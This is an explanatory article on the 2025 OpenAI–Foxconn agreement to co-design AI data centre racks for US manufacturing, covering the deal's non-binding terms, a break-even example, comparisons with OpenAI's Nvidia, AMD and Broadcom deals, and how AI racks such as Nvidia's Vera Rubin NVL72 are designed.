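# The OpenAI–Foxconn agreement to design and build AI data centre hardware in the United States

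## What OpenAI and Foxconn agreed, and why

In November 2025 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, and Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, agreed to design AI data centre hardware together and prepare for manufacturing it in the United States. The main product is the AI rack, a cabinet of processors, switches, power equipment and cooling that a manufacturer builds and sells as one computing system. A large AI data centre houses thousands of these racks and supplies them with electricity, cooling and network connections.

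OpenAI (2025) published the terms in a statement on 20 November. OpenAI shares what it knows about upcoming hardware needs, and Foxconn uses this to design and develop equipment that it will make in its US factories. OpenAI gets early access to evaluate the systems and an option, but no obligation, to buy them.

Foxconn announced the agreement on 21 November at Hon Hai Tech Day, its annual technology show in Taipei, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared by video. The two dates differ largely because of time zones. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Teams With Foxconn to Design AI Data Center Hardware* (2025) is time-stamped 1:12 a.m. UTC on 21 November, which was late afternoon on the 20th in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, and morning on the 21st in Taipei.

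### Racks, accelerators and gigawatts

Data centres kept their servers (the computers that do the work) in racks long before the AI boom. An AI rack is tailored to AI work and holds chips, cables and other equipment (Lee, 2025, *Foxconn can make 1,000 AI racks a week*). Its most important chips are accelerators, which are built for the arithmetic of AI models. The most common accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. OpenAI has also been designing its own accelerator with Broadcom, another American chipmaker. One of Nvidia's current rack designs holds 72 GPUs, joined by cables and switches so that they can work together on the same model.

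The AI industry measures its largest data centres by the electrical power they can draw, in gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is a billion watts, enough to power roughly 750,000 American homes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*.

A rough conversion from gigawatts to racks is possible with the figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), in which the research group Epoch AI explains how it estimates the computing that AI developers use. For Nvidia's GB300, a GPU system that came into use around the time of the agreement, Epoch AI assumes 1,944 watts of server power per GPU. It then adds about 14% for the computing equipment outside the servers:

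72 GPUs × 1,944 watts × 1.14 ≈ 160 kilowatts per rack

At that rate, one gigawatt supports roughly 6,300 racks. The number falls as racks become denser and draw more power, so it is only a guide to scale.

A gigawatt is also an imperfect measure of computing, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the power behind it about tripled.

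### The two companies

Foxconn, formally Hon Hai Precision Industry, is the world's largest contract manufacturer of electronics. A contract manufacturer makes products that other companies sell or use under their own names, and may also help design them. Fortune (2023) called this a "behind-the-scenes" model in an article on Foxconn's plan to repeat it with electric cars. Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, had said he hoped to make cars for Tesla one day.

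Foxconn is best known for assembling iPhones for Apple, but servers have become its larger business. By the time of the agreement, Foxconn was Nvidia's main maker of AI racks, and Liu put its share of the world AI server market at about 40%, according to Focus Taiwan's *Hon Hai in talks with OpenAI on data center cooperation* (2025). In the second quarter of 2026, the division that includes AI servers brought in 51% of Foxconn's revenue, the first time its share had exceeded half in a quarter, according to AsiaOne's *Foxconn working on a new tie-up with OpenAI, says there is* (2026).

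OpenAI wants to shape the design of hardware but owns hardly any, which is unusual. Its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), reports in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that its computing capacity grew from 0.2 GW in 2023 to 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. Virtually all of that capacity belongs to cloud companies, which rent out the use of their computers. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as the main ones. OpenAI rents by choice, and Friar described "partnering rather than owning" as a way to keep the balance sheet light and avoid committing to more capacity than demand has justified.

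OpenAI has continued to rent computing capacity since the agreement. In August 2026 it signed a 20-year lease on a planned campus in Ohio with at least 10 GW of new energy infrastructure. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will own and operate the site, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). In November 2026 the cloud company TensorWave agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of computing on AMD chips over six years, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026).

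Foxconn was already making hardware for OpenAI's use before November 2025, but OpenAI rented the machines and was not Foxconn's customer. As Chen pointed out in *Foxconn confirms OpenAI partnership, doubling down on trillion-dollar compute race*, Oracle is the principal cloud provider for Stargate, OpenAI's programme of large US data centres, and Foxconn is Oracle's largest supplier of AI servers. Lessons OpenAI learned from running the machines had to pass through Oracle or Nvidia before they could affect Foxconn's designs.

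The agreement changes Foxconn's role from indirect supplier to direct collaborator, according to the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, cited in TrendForce's *Foxconn Teams Up With OpenAI on AI Hardware*. Nikkei's sources expected Foxconn to understand better what the end users of its racks experience, and so to develop rack designs faster.

### The three efforts

OpenAI divided the work into three efforts but specified no quantity, factory or completion date for any of them, so they are best read as a programme of work rather than a delivery schedule.

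OpenAI and Foxconn intend to co-design, engineer and develop multiple generations of AI data centre racks in parallel. The usual alternative, finishing one generation before starting the next, leaves the manufacturer to catch up whenever the needs of the models change. Altman told the Taipei audience that new AI models require new types of hardware, from the racks to the cooling and power systems, according to TrendForce. OpenAI contributes its infrastructure roadmap, which sets out its plans for the computing it will need in later years. Because the generations overlap, Foxconn's engineers have to settle parts of a later rack before anyone has much experience of running the earlier one, which makes the roadmap especially valuable and mistakes in it more expensive.

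The word "co-design" leaves some doubt about how OpenAI and Foxconn will divide the work. OpenAI wrote in one passage of its statement that the companies would design the racks together, and in another that its insight would "help inform" Foxconn's own design work. Altman's video message fits the second description. He said Foxconn would use the shared insights to design and prototype equipment that could be manufactured in the United States, CNBC reported. On that account, OpenAI mainly supplies requirements and Foxconn does most of the engineering.

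OpenAI and Foxconn plan to improve the rack's architecture, which is the choice and arrangement of its parts, so that factories across the United States can build it. They want to buy from more domestic suppliers and do more of the testing and assembly locally. They also plan to use more chipsets, or groups of chips that work together, though OpenAI did not say which ones. Racks that work with more than one company's accelerators would be useful to OpenAI. It had recently made large agreements with both Nvidia and its rival AMD, and was working on its own chip with Broadcom, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI and Taiwan's Foxconn to partner in AI hardware design and manufacturing* (2025).

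Foxconn is also to manufacture cabling, networking, cooling and power systems for AI data centres in the United States, where it already has factories in states including Wisconsin, Ohio and Texas. Accelerators cannot run without enough power and cooling, and a shortage of any one of these parts can delay a whole data centre.

### What each company hoped to gain

Altman's first reason was scarcity. In the video, he said that demand for critical components was "already far outpacing supply" and would continue to do so for years (Foxconn, 2025). OpenAI's own plans were a large part of that demand. On the day of the announcement, Zaheer Kachwala of Reuters reported that Altman had spoken of spending $1.4 trillion to develop 30 GW of computing. At 6,300 racks per gigawatt, 30 GW comes to about 190,000 racks. Foxconn could build about 1,000 AI racks a week for all its customers at the time, so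 OpenAI's plan alone would have taken up its entire output for more than three and a half years.

The other reason was to build up American industry. Altman called AI infrastructure "a generational opportunity to reindustrialize America" and wanted the core technologies of the period built there. Scarcity cannot explain this part of the agreement, since racks from any country would relieve a shortage. OpenAI argued that domestic supply chains would be more resilient and get systems into use faster, and that American workers and manufacturers would share in the benefits. Domestic production also had a political advantage. According to CNBC-TV18's *OpenAI partner Foxconn plans multibillion-dollar US AI push* (2025), Foxconn was meeting a key demand of the Trump administration by making servers in the United States.

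Two months after the Foxconn agreement, OpenAI invited proposals from other companies that make, or are ready to make, data centre hardware in the United States. It repeated its case for reindustrialisation in the same document, *Strengthening the US AI supply chain through domestic manufacturing* (2026). The invitation covered computing, power and cooling equipment, much of which the Foxconn agreement also covers.

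In OpenAI's statement, Liu based the case for the partnership on Foxconn's size, calling the company "the world's largest manufacturer of AI data servers" and offering "trusted, scalable infrastructure". At the technology show, Liu put more weight on vertical integration, meaning that Foxconn makes many of the parts as well as assembling them. Foxconn makes about 40% of the components in each rack, according to Taiwanese press reports cited by TrendForce. A company that makes its own parts can change a connector or a power unit along with the rack, without waiting for an outside supplier to agree.

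Foxconn also wanted to draw on OpenAI's experience of equipment failures. In a Bloomberg interview reported by CNBC-TV18, Liu described OpenAI as the largest user of AI computing, with long experience of what can go wrong in computing, power and cooling equipment. Problems tend to occur in the first few months after a data centre starts up, and Liu said the two companies would focus on that period. Both companies had concluded that AI data centres needed a new architecture. Liu and Altman had already discussed the subject at length in Foxconn's offices in Taiwan, and Chen dates a private meeting between them to Altman's visit to the island in the autumn of 2024.

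The agreement gave Foxconn a closer connection to a customer with enormous ambitions when Foxconn was trying to depend less on the iPhone. On an earnings call shortly before the announcement, Liu cited Altman's aim of building one gigawatt of computing every week and said this would create a market worth about $50 billion a week. That rate equals 52 GW a year, about 27 times the computing OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. By the end of April 2026, OpenAI had signed contracts for 10 GW of capacity in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026). This was years ahead of OpenAI's own target, but equal to only ten weeks of construction at the rate Liu cited.

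Foxconn's interest does not depend entirely on OpenAI reaching such numbers. Liu told CNBC that whichever AI models and GPU makers succeed, all of them will need hardware, systems and components. OpenAI agreed to share insight into needs "across the AI industry", and Altman also spoke of supplying the industry and not just OpenAI. The wording suggests that Foxconn could also sell the designs to other customers, which would help to explain why it was willing to begin the work without an order.

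## How an option to buy works without a promise to buy

Under the agreement, Foxconn designs the racks around the needs OpenAI describes. OpenAI evaluates them early, while Foxconn can still change them cheaply, and only then decides whether to buy.

OpenAI called its deal with Foxconn an "initial agreement" and wrote that it includes no "purchase commitments or financial obligations". Reuters reported that Foxconn described the same terms. "Financial obligations" is the broader phrase because it also covers payments such as a design fee, a deposit or a cancellation charge. On a plain reading, OpenAI owes Foxconn none of these, even if it never buys a rack.

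Some press accounts went further than the companies did. Song, in *Foxconn steps up AI push with OpenAI hardware pact*, called the agreement non-binding and wrote that OpenAI would have "priority review rights". The agreement has no financial obligations, but it could still bind the companies in other ways, such as requiring them to keep each other's plans confidential. Neither company has said whether it does. "Priority" would also put OpenAI ahead of Foxconn's other customers, while OpenAI's own phrase, "early access", means only that it sees the systems at an early stage.

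### What the companies did not publish

An option on shares or on a plot of land normally fixes a price and a last date for using it, and the holder usually pays a fee. OpenAI and Foxconn published no such details. The missing terms include:

- The price of a rack, or a formula for setting it. Without one, OpenAI has no protection if prices rise before it decides.
- The quantity OpenAI may buy. Foxconn needs a figure before it can sensibly reserve factory space or order parts.
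- An expiry date. A long option is worth more to OpenAI, but it leaves Foxconn uncertain for longer.
- Exclusivity in either direction, meaning whether OpenAI may develop similar racks with another manufacturer and whether Foxconn may sell these racks to OpenAI's competitors.
- Ownership of the designs. If Foxconn owns them, OpenAI cannot simply take them to another factory. If OpenAI owns part of them, Foxconn may need permission to sell the racks to anyone else.
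- Who pays for prototypes. The absence of financial obligations suggests that Foxconn does, but the companies could share the cost under a separate agreement.

The companies may have settled some of these points privately, but on the published terms the option is weaker than it sounds, because any large customer can ask Foxconn to sell it racks. OpenAI's advantages over other customers are its influence on the design and its early look at the resulting hardware.

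It is also unclear who would use the option, since OpenAI rents nearly all of its computing from cloud companies such as Oracle. OpenAI did not say whether it could transfer the option to one of these providers. A provider could also place an ordinary order with Foxconn for racks of the new design, in which case the joint work would have succeeded even though OpenAI never used its option.

### What each company gains and risks

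The main benefit to OpenAI is more time to decide. A company that orders racks years ahead has to guess which accelerators will perform best, how much computing its customers will want and how much money it will have. OpenAI can test the equipment before deciding whether to order, and if another manufacturer offers something better, it can buy that instead.

While OpenAI waits to order, other customers can book Foxconn's capacity ahead of it. Liu said in an autumn 2026 interview that customers had booked all of Foxconn's AI server capacity for at least the next year and a half, according to 快科技's *鸿海：未来18个月AI服务器产能已被订满* (2026), a Chinese news report. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Foxconn targets 50% control of global AI server market* that the bookings run "through 2028". Liu plans to raise Foxconn's share of that market to about 45% in 2027, so capacity should grow. But he also warned that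 over-investment can kill a company, so Foxconn has little reason to hold production lines open for a customer that may not order.

OpenAI also shares its roadmap with Foxconn, which could help Foxconn build better racks for OpenAI's competitors. The companies have not published any limits on how Foxconn may use the roadmap.

Until someone places an order, Foxconn mainly gains information about what a very large user plans to run, which can help it decide which cooling equipment, power systems and connectors to develop. In exchange, it risks spending engineers' time on racks that nobody orders, or that fit OpenAI's needs so closely that other buyers do not want them.

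Foxconn probably did not promise to design AI racks with OpenAI alone, because in June 2026 it announced that it would work with the American chipmaker Intel on "next-generation AI infrastructure", including racks (*Hon Hai Technology Group Announces Strategic Collaboration with Intel*, 2026). The announcement does not show that Foxconn is reusing anything it learned from OpenAI.

Foxconn can offer the rack design to other companies if OpenAI chooses another supplier, but if OpenAI stops ordering because demand for AI has fallen, those companies will probably be cutting back too. Asked what would happen if a major customer cut its spending, Liu said that growth elsewhere could make up for one customer's weakness, but that a slowdown across the industry would be a greater challenge, 快科技 reported.

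### A break-even example

A simple formula shows how large an order Foxconn would need to recover the cost of its design work:

p × N × g + V = D

Here p is the chance that an order comes, N is the number of racks in it, and g is Foxconn's gross profit on each rack (the price minus the direct cost of making it). V is the profit from selling the design to other buyers, and D is the cost of the design work. Foxconn breaks even on average when the two sides are equal.

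Neither company has published these figures for the joint work, so the example rests on assumptions:

- A rack sells for $3.5 million.
- Foxconn keeps 6.02% of that as gross profit, close to what it earns on its business as a whole. This makes g about $210,700.
- The design work costs $50 million.
- Nobody else buys the design, so V is zero.

If the order is certain (p = 1), Foxconn needs $50 million ÷ $210,700 ≈ 237.3 racks, or 238 rounded up. If the chance of an order is one half, the order must be twice as large to give the same average return, so Foxconn needs 475 racks.

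The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as some variations show. Each row changes one of them and keeps the others as above.

| Assumption changed | Racks needed if the order is certain | Racks needed at a 50% chance |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 238 | 475 |
| A rack sells for $4 million | 208 | 416 |
| Other buyers bring $20 million in profit | 143 | 285 |
| The design work costs $200 million | 950 | 1,899 |
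| Foxconn would have won nine in ten of the racks anyway | 2,374 | 4,747 |

The $4 million price per rack is an estimate, not a disclosed contract price. According to 张's *鸿海首度拿下SpaceX AI服务器代工订单，规模达520亿美元*, Taiwanese press reports put SpaceX's order with Foxconn at about 13,000 racks of Nvidia's GB300 system, for a total of $52 billion at that price. The estimate still suggests that $3.5 million is a reasonable starting point.

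Foxconn could make about 1,000 AI racks a week in late 2025, so an order of 238 would take it less than two days. An order for a full gigawatt, or roughly 6,300 racks, would justify the $50 million even if Foxconn saw only a 4% chance of getting it. On these figures, Foxconn could reasonably do the work even if it doubted that OpenAI would ever buy.

The last row of the table is the main reason for caution, because Foxconn already made racks for OpenAI's use, through Oracle, before the agreement. If Foxconn would have made most of the new racks anyway, it earns only the profit on the additional ones from the design work. To break even, it would then need a one-gigawatt order to be about 38% likely, rather than 4%. The formula also uses gross profit, which leaves out general overheads and the years Foxconn might wait for an order, so the true break-even points are higher.

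### Is the agreement only publicity?

There are good reasons to be suspicious of the agreement. Liu hinted at the partnership on an earnings call on 12 November 2025, nine days before Foxconn announced it at its own technology show (Tu and Kuo, 2025, *Potential Foxconn-OpenAI partnership to deepen AI hardware-software integrated ecosystem*). Investors were eager for news about AI but also worried about a bubble. Malay Mail's *OpenAI turns to Foxconn to help build the next wave of AI* (2025) described the agreement as the latest in a string of infrastructure deals for OpenAI. Both companies could expect favourable coverage while risking little. They also set no quantity or delivery date, so nobody can show that they have missed one.

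Early design work can shorten the time between an order and the first delivery. Before it can deliver a new rack, a manufacturer has to agree the requirements, design the rack, build and test prototypes, find suppliers and prepare a production line. Suppose this preparation takes 12 months and production takes another six. Completing the preparation before the customer orders would cut the wait from 18 months to six.

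This saving depends on free factory capacity. If Foxconn had no room for a new order for 18 months, it could do all the preparation while the customer waited, and an early start would save nothing. Given what Liu said about bookings in 2026, this is a serious problem for the argument. The problem is smaller if a cloud company that already has a place in the queue can switch its order to the new design. Foxconn's existing business with Oracle makes that possible, at least in principle.

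A year later, on 30 October 2026, Liu again spoke at Foxconn's annual technology event. He told reporters that another collaboration with OpenAI was in the works and that he had met Altman that day, but gave few details, according to AsiaOne's *Foxconn working on a new tie-up with OpenAI* (2026). His remarks are evidence that the companies were still working together, but a rack in testing would be much better evidence of progress.

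The sceptics are right that the announcement is a poor guide to future sales. Their case against the design work is weaker, because a fairly small amount of additional business could cover its cost.

### How the Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom deals compare

OpenAI announced three much larger hardware deals in the two months before the Foxconn agreement. The deals involving the most money were not the most binding.

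| Partner and date | What they announced | Form at the start | Developments by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 22 September 2025 | At least 10 GW of Nvidia systems and up to $100 billion of investment in OpenAI | Letter of intent | Nvidia guaranteed part of OpenAI's lease payments in Ohio |
| AMD, 6 October 2025 | 6 GW of AMD accelerators, with AMD shares as an incentive | Contract | TensorWave agreed to supply OpenAI with computing on AMD chips |
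| Broadcom, 13 October 2025 | 10 GW of accelerators designed by OpenAI | Term sheet for the racks | The joint chip had a name, Jalapeño, with most of the deployment still to come |
| Foxconn, 20 November 2025 | Joint design of racks and an option to buy | No purchase commitment | Liu spoke of another collaboration |

The Nvidia deal changed the most. It was set out in a letter of intent, which describes what companies plan to do, usually without obliging them to do it. Nvidia intended to invest in stages as OpenAI put each gigawatt into use, and OpenAI (2025) expected to settle the details "in the coming weeks". Ten weeks later, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told an investors' conference that the companies still had no definitive agreement (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia had already warned in a quarterly filing, which the technology site Wccftech quoted, that there was "no assurance"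 it would reach one.

By February 2026, Nvidia's planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI looked much less firm. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei that it was "never a commitment" and that Nvidia would consider each funding round separately (Wu and Lichtenberg, 2026, *Pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was ‘never a commitment’*). He expected Nvidia to invest a very large amount in OpenAI's next round, but far less than $100 billion. On whether the first gigawatt was on schedule, he said "it's up to OpenAI".

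Nvidia did take on a binding obligation six months later, in August 2026, when it agreed to guarantee some of the lease and power payments at OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio, up to a total of $105 billion. According to its quarterly filing (Nvidia, 2026), the guarantees cover leases for about 4.25 GW of computing equipment, and Nvidia pays only if the OpenAI affiliate renting the site defaults in certain ways. Each guarantee takes effect when its lease begins. Nvidia expects the first of nine construction phases to be complete in its 2029 financial year, which starts at the end of January 2028. It also has an option to support about 3.8 GW more, which explains why *Nvidia swaps credit support for exclusive chip sales* (Hess, 2026) described the site as an 8 GW campus.

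In return, the campus will use only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. Foxconn is Nvidia's main rack maker, so this could bring it a good deal of work. 4.25 GW would supply about 27,000 GB300 racks, though later racks will each draw more power. Foxconn could get those orders even if OpenAI doesn't use its option. The Foxconn agreement also includes the idea of racks that work with more companies' chips, but the exclusivity limits how OpenAI can use them at its largest planned site.

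AMD's deal was firmer from the start and gave OpenAI a reason to go through with it. AMD issued OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a set price. OpenAI can buy the shares in stages as it deploys AMD chips, provided AMD's share price also reaches certain targets. Foxconn has announced no similar reward that OpenAI would lose by leaving its option unused.

Under the TensorWave agreement, OpenAI can use AMD's chips without buying them itself. The chip is AMD's MI455X, according to Dina, and the 457 megawatts would be nearly 8% of the 6 GW target if all of it counts. At the GB300's density, that much power would support about 2,900 racks. This is about six times the order Foxconn would need in the first break-even example at a 50% chance, so a single contract with a mid-sized cloud company could greatly affect Foxconn's return.

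OpenAI's deal with Broadcom was partly binding. The two companies already had agreements to develop and supply the accelerator, and they added a term sheet for racks containing it. A term sheet summarises the main terms and usually comes before a full contract. The companies planned to start installing the racks in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029, so late 2026 is too early to judge whether OpenAI will take the full 10 GW.

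Foxconn's agreement was the least binding of the four, but it avoided a problem that investors saw in some of the others. Wu and Lichtenberg describe a growing concern that chip companies were investing in their own customers, which then bought their chips, making demand look stronger than it was. Foxconn announced no investment in OpenAI, and OpenAI announced no order with Foxconn, so the agreement added nothing to either company's reported sales. Foxconn also had no figure like Nvidia's $100 billion, which Nvidia spent months explaining was not a promise.

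## How an AI rack is designed

Nvidia's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a good example of AI rack design, and Foxconn is one of the companies that build it. Nvidia was starting to ship the rack in August 2026 and expected $20 billion of sales in one quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*.

### From the chip to the rack

The accelerator in this rack is the Rubin GPU. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside its processor and hold the AI model and the data in use. Nvidia lists 288 gigabytes (GB) of HBM per GPU, which the processor can read at 19.2 terabytes (TB), or 19,200 GB, per second. The amount of memory limits how large a model the GPU can hold, and the reading speed, or bandwidth, limits how fast the model can run.

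Two GPUs share a circuit board with a Vera CPU, a general-purpose processor that feeds them data and schedules their work. Nvidia calls this board a superchip. The CPU has up to 1.5 TB of slower memory of its own, which the GPUs can also use through a direct link.

Two superchips go into a compute tray, a flat drawer that slides into the rack. The tray also holds network cards, power and cooling connections, and a separate processor for storage and security. A tray of the previous generation took more than an hour and a half to assemble. Nvidia says the new one takes about five minutes, largely because circuit boards have replaced the loose cables. Nvidia calls the tray cable-free, although Tom's Hardware's *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* reports that it has two cables and no hoses or fans.

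Nine switch trays connect the GPUs to one another, and any GPU can reach any other at the same speed. Each tray has four switch chips for NVLink, Nvidia's own link between GPUs. The signals pass through a spine at the back of the rack. Tom's Hardware reported that the spine contains 5,000 copper cables with a total length of more than two miles.

The frame holds the 18 compute trays and nine switch trays and carries electricity and coolant to them.

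| Level | GPUs | HBM | HBM bandwidth | NVLink bandwidth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPU | 1 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 3 TB/s |
| Superchip | 2 | 576 GB | 38.5 TB/s | 6 TB/s |
| Compute tray | 4 | 1.15 TB | 77 TB/s | 12 TB/s |
| Rack | 72 | 20.7 TB | 1,400 TB/s | 216 TB/s |

The compute tray's figures are those of one GPU multiplied by four, and the other figures come from Nvidia's product page. The page does not list the rack's weight, but Particle News' *Nvidia details Vera Rubin AI rack with 10x performance per watt* cites Nvidia for a weight of nearly two tons. The article also gives a total of about 1.3 million components from more than 80 suppliers.

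Many descriptions of the rack give higher bandwidths because they use figures that Nvidia lowered in 2026. In its June datasheet, Nvidia listed preliminary figures of 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth per GPU and 260 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth per rack. Amir (2026) reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* that Nvidia had edited the specifications by the end of October. The new figures are about 13% lower for memory and 17% lower for NVLink.

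### Why the rack replaced the server

An AI server typically holds eight GPUs joined by fast links, and a slower network connects it to other servers. Nvidia still sells an eight-GPU system with Rubin chips and a total of 2.3 TB of HBM. This design works well for a model that fits on eight GPUs. A larger model has to be spread over more GPUs, which then exchange intermediate results repeatedly as they produce each piece of text.

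A Rubin GPU can exchange data with the other GPUs in its rack at 3 TB/s over NVLink. With GPUs outside the rack, it uses the ordinary network and can exchange only 0.45 TB/s, less than a sixth as much.

Many of the largest models use a design called mixture of experts, which makes the problem worse. The developer divides parts of the model into many smaller networks, or experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). This reduces computation, but the experts are on different GPUs, so tokens have to travel between them in unpredictable patterns. If the links are too slow, expensive GPUs sit idle until the data arrives.

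Putting 72 GPUs behind one set of fast switches keeps more of this traffic inside the rack. Copper cables can carry such fast signals only over short distances, so the GPUs have to be close together. This concentrates more heat in the rack than fans can easily remove. A Vera Rubin rack can draw more than 200 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware. Because the tray layout affects the cooling and the cooling affects the frame, engineers have to design all three as one product.

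Google's own AI chips worked at rack scale before Nvidia's previous generation, Blackwell, according to Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) in *Vera Rubin*, although Nvidia describes Blackwell as the first generation with a rack-scale architecture. They also list rack systems from Amazon and AMD. Several companies with different chips have adopted similar designs, which suggests that the AI models themselves are driving the change.

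A fault can also affect more GPUs in a larger unit. A problem in one server affects eight GPUs, while a problem in a rack's switches could affect 72. To limit the disruption, Nvidia's system reroutes traffic around a failed switch and lets technicians replace a switch tray while the rack runs. They still have to take a compute tray offline to repair it.

### What OpenAI can tell Foxconn

A rack designer needs to know how much memory to provide, how fast the links should be and how many chips have to work together. OpenAI can estimate these from its plans for future models, starting with their size.

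A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learns during training. The memory they need is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes that store each one. Nvidia uses a model with 2 trillion parameters in some of its performance projections. In a compact four-bit format, each parameter takes half a byte:

2 trillion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1 TB

One Rubin GPU has 0.288 TB of HBM, so the weights need at least four GPUs. The weights take up only about 5% of the rack's 20.7 TB of HBM. The table shows the same calculation for other sizes and formats.

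| Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Memory for weights | GPUs needed | Share of the rack's HBM |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 trillion | 0.5 | 0.5 TB | 2 | 2% |
| 2 trillion | 0.5 | 1 TB | 4 | 5% |
| 2 trillion | 2 | 4 TB | 14 | 19% |
| 10 trillion | 0.5 | 5 TB | 18 | 24% |
| 10 trillion | 2 | 20 TB | 70 | 97% |

The memory a model needs depends as much on its number format as on its size. Moving from two bytes per parameter to half a byte cuts the memory by three quarters, or slightly less in practice because four-bit formats also store some scaling factors. A developer that expects to use four-bit formats should therefore say so early in the design.

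Context length, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, can affect memory needs more than the weights do. The GPUs store intermediate results for every token in a conversation in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. Each user needs a separate cache. Its size per token varies widely, but 100 kilobytes is plausible for a large model. At that size, a conversation of 32,000 tokens needs 3.2 GB, and one of 400,000 tokens needs 40 GB.

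One copy of the 1 TB model leaves 19.7 TB free in the rack, enough for about 6,100 of the shorter conversations or about 490 of the longer ones. A developer planning AI agents that work for hours on long documents therefore needs a different rack, or many more racks, than a developer planning a simple chatbot.

Designers can also move part of the cache out of HBM. Nvidia offers a shared layer of flash storage to hold the cache for paused conversations, for instance while an agent runs a program. OpenAI knows how often its agents pause and for how long, and that information would help Foxconn decide how much of this cheaper storage to include. Memory costs were rising sharply in 2026 because of a global shortage, according to Particle News, so unnecessary HBM would be expensive.

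Memory bandwidth limits how fast a model can answer. To produce each token, a GPU has to read the weights involved and the conversation's cache from memory. Reading all 288 GB of a GPU's memory at 19.2 TB/s takes 15 milliseconds. If every token required a full read, a user could get at most about 67 tokens a second, however fast the GPU's arithmetic was.

Spreading the model over more GPUs shortens the wait because each GPU has less to read, so a service may run a model on 72 GPUs even though the weights fit on four. But every added GPU also has to exchange data with the others, and at some point the links between them limit the speed. According to the software engineer chuanli11 (2026) in *Vera Rubin NVL72*, memory bandwidth helps most when the GPUs read a large cache to produce text, a faster link between CPU and GPU helps when part of the cache moves out of HBM, and faster NVLink helps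 mixture-of-experts models. The CPU's extra memory is useful for keeping large datasets nearby.

A common training method stores about 16 bytes per parameter, because it keeps corrections and running averages along with the weights. For the 2-trillion-parameter model that comes to 32 TB, which would fill the memory of more than one and a half racks. Developers use far more racks than this to finish training in a reasonable time, so the network between racks matters much more in training than in serving users.

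Nvidia already sells different racks for different work. Besides the NVL72, its Vera Rubin family includes a rack for very fast responses, one with only CPUs, one for storage and one for networking. The CPU rack can hold up to 256 processors, which suits agents that spend much of their time running ordinary programs. OpenAI's forecast of how its work will divide between training, chat and agents could therefore affect both which racks Foxconn develops and what goes into them.

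OpenAI can tell Nvidia what it needs directly, without going through Foxconn. A reporter from Tom's Hardware saw Vera Rubin racks in one of Nvidia's engineering labs running workloads for OpenAI, apparently including a model called GPT-Rosalind. Nvidia's engineers could learn from OpenAI's use of the racks before general shipments began.

### Why Foxconn designs several generations at once

Nvidia aims to release a new generation of AI chips about once a year. Vera Rubin first shipped about nine months after the GB300 arrived. If a manufacturer needs 12 months to prepare a new rack, as in the earlier example, and starts only when the current generation arrives, it will not be ready when the next one ships.

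The number of rack generations a manufacturer has in development at any time is roughly the development time divided by the interval between new chips. If a rack takes 24 months to develop and a new chip comes out every 12 months, the manufacturer is working on two generations at once. These durations are assumptions, but generations overlap whenever a rack takes longer to design and qualify than the interval between chips. Qualification means testing that the rack meets its requirements and that a factory can build it reliably.

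Designers can reduce the work by keeping the frame and changing what goes into it. Chu and colleagues describe Vera Rubin as the second generation of Nvidia's Oberon rack architecture. NVIDIA's *Hardware*, the manual for the earlier GB200, describes the same basic layout of 18 compute trays, nine switch trays and a copper connection at the back. A factory that has built one generation can reuse much of its equipment and experience for the next.

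Changing the frame is riskier. Nvidia's next rack design, Kyber, was due in 2027 but was rumoured in July 2026 to be delayed until 2028. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* that Nvidia said "our roadmap is intact", but that Huang did not address the Kyber rumours. If the rumours are right, the new frame is a chip generation late, which would hurt any manufacturer that had stopped improving the older design to concentrate on the new one.

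A team that starts early also relies on figures that may change, as Nvidia's bandwidth figures did between June and October 2026. It can protect itself by leaving spare capacity in the power, cooling and network connections, but the customer pays for that capacity whether or not it is needed.

### What "more chipsets" requires

For the rack's designers, OpenAI's plan to use more chipsets means that boards from different chipmakers have to work with at least some of the same equipment:

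- The frame needs the right width, depth and rails for each maker's trays, and has to bear their weight.
- The power feed has to supply each board at a suitable voltage, with enough current for the most demanding one.
- The coolant has to arrive at a suitable temperature and rate of flow, through connectors that fit.
- The management software has to recognise faults and leaks in each type of tray.

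The fast links between accelerators are harder to share across vendors. NVLink works with Nvidia's GPUs and switches, while AMD's current rack uses a different system. Replacing Nvidia's trays with AMD's would therefore mean replacing the switches and the spine too.

AMD's Helios rack resembles Nvidia's in some ways. It holds 72 MI455X accelerators in 18 trays of four, and AMD announced full production in July 2026, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews (*AMD запустила стоечную платформу Helios AI с 72 Instinct MI455X*, 2026). Microsoft is an early user, according to Singal (*Helios marks AMD's biggest AI infrastructure push yet*, 2026).

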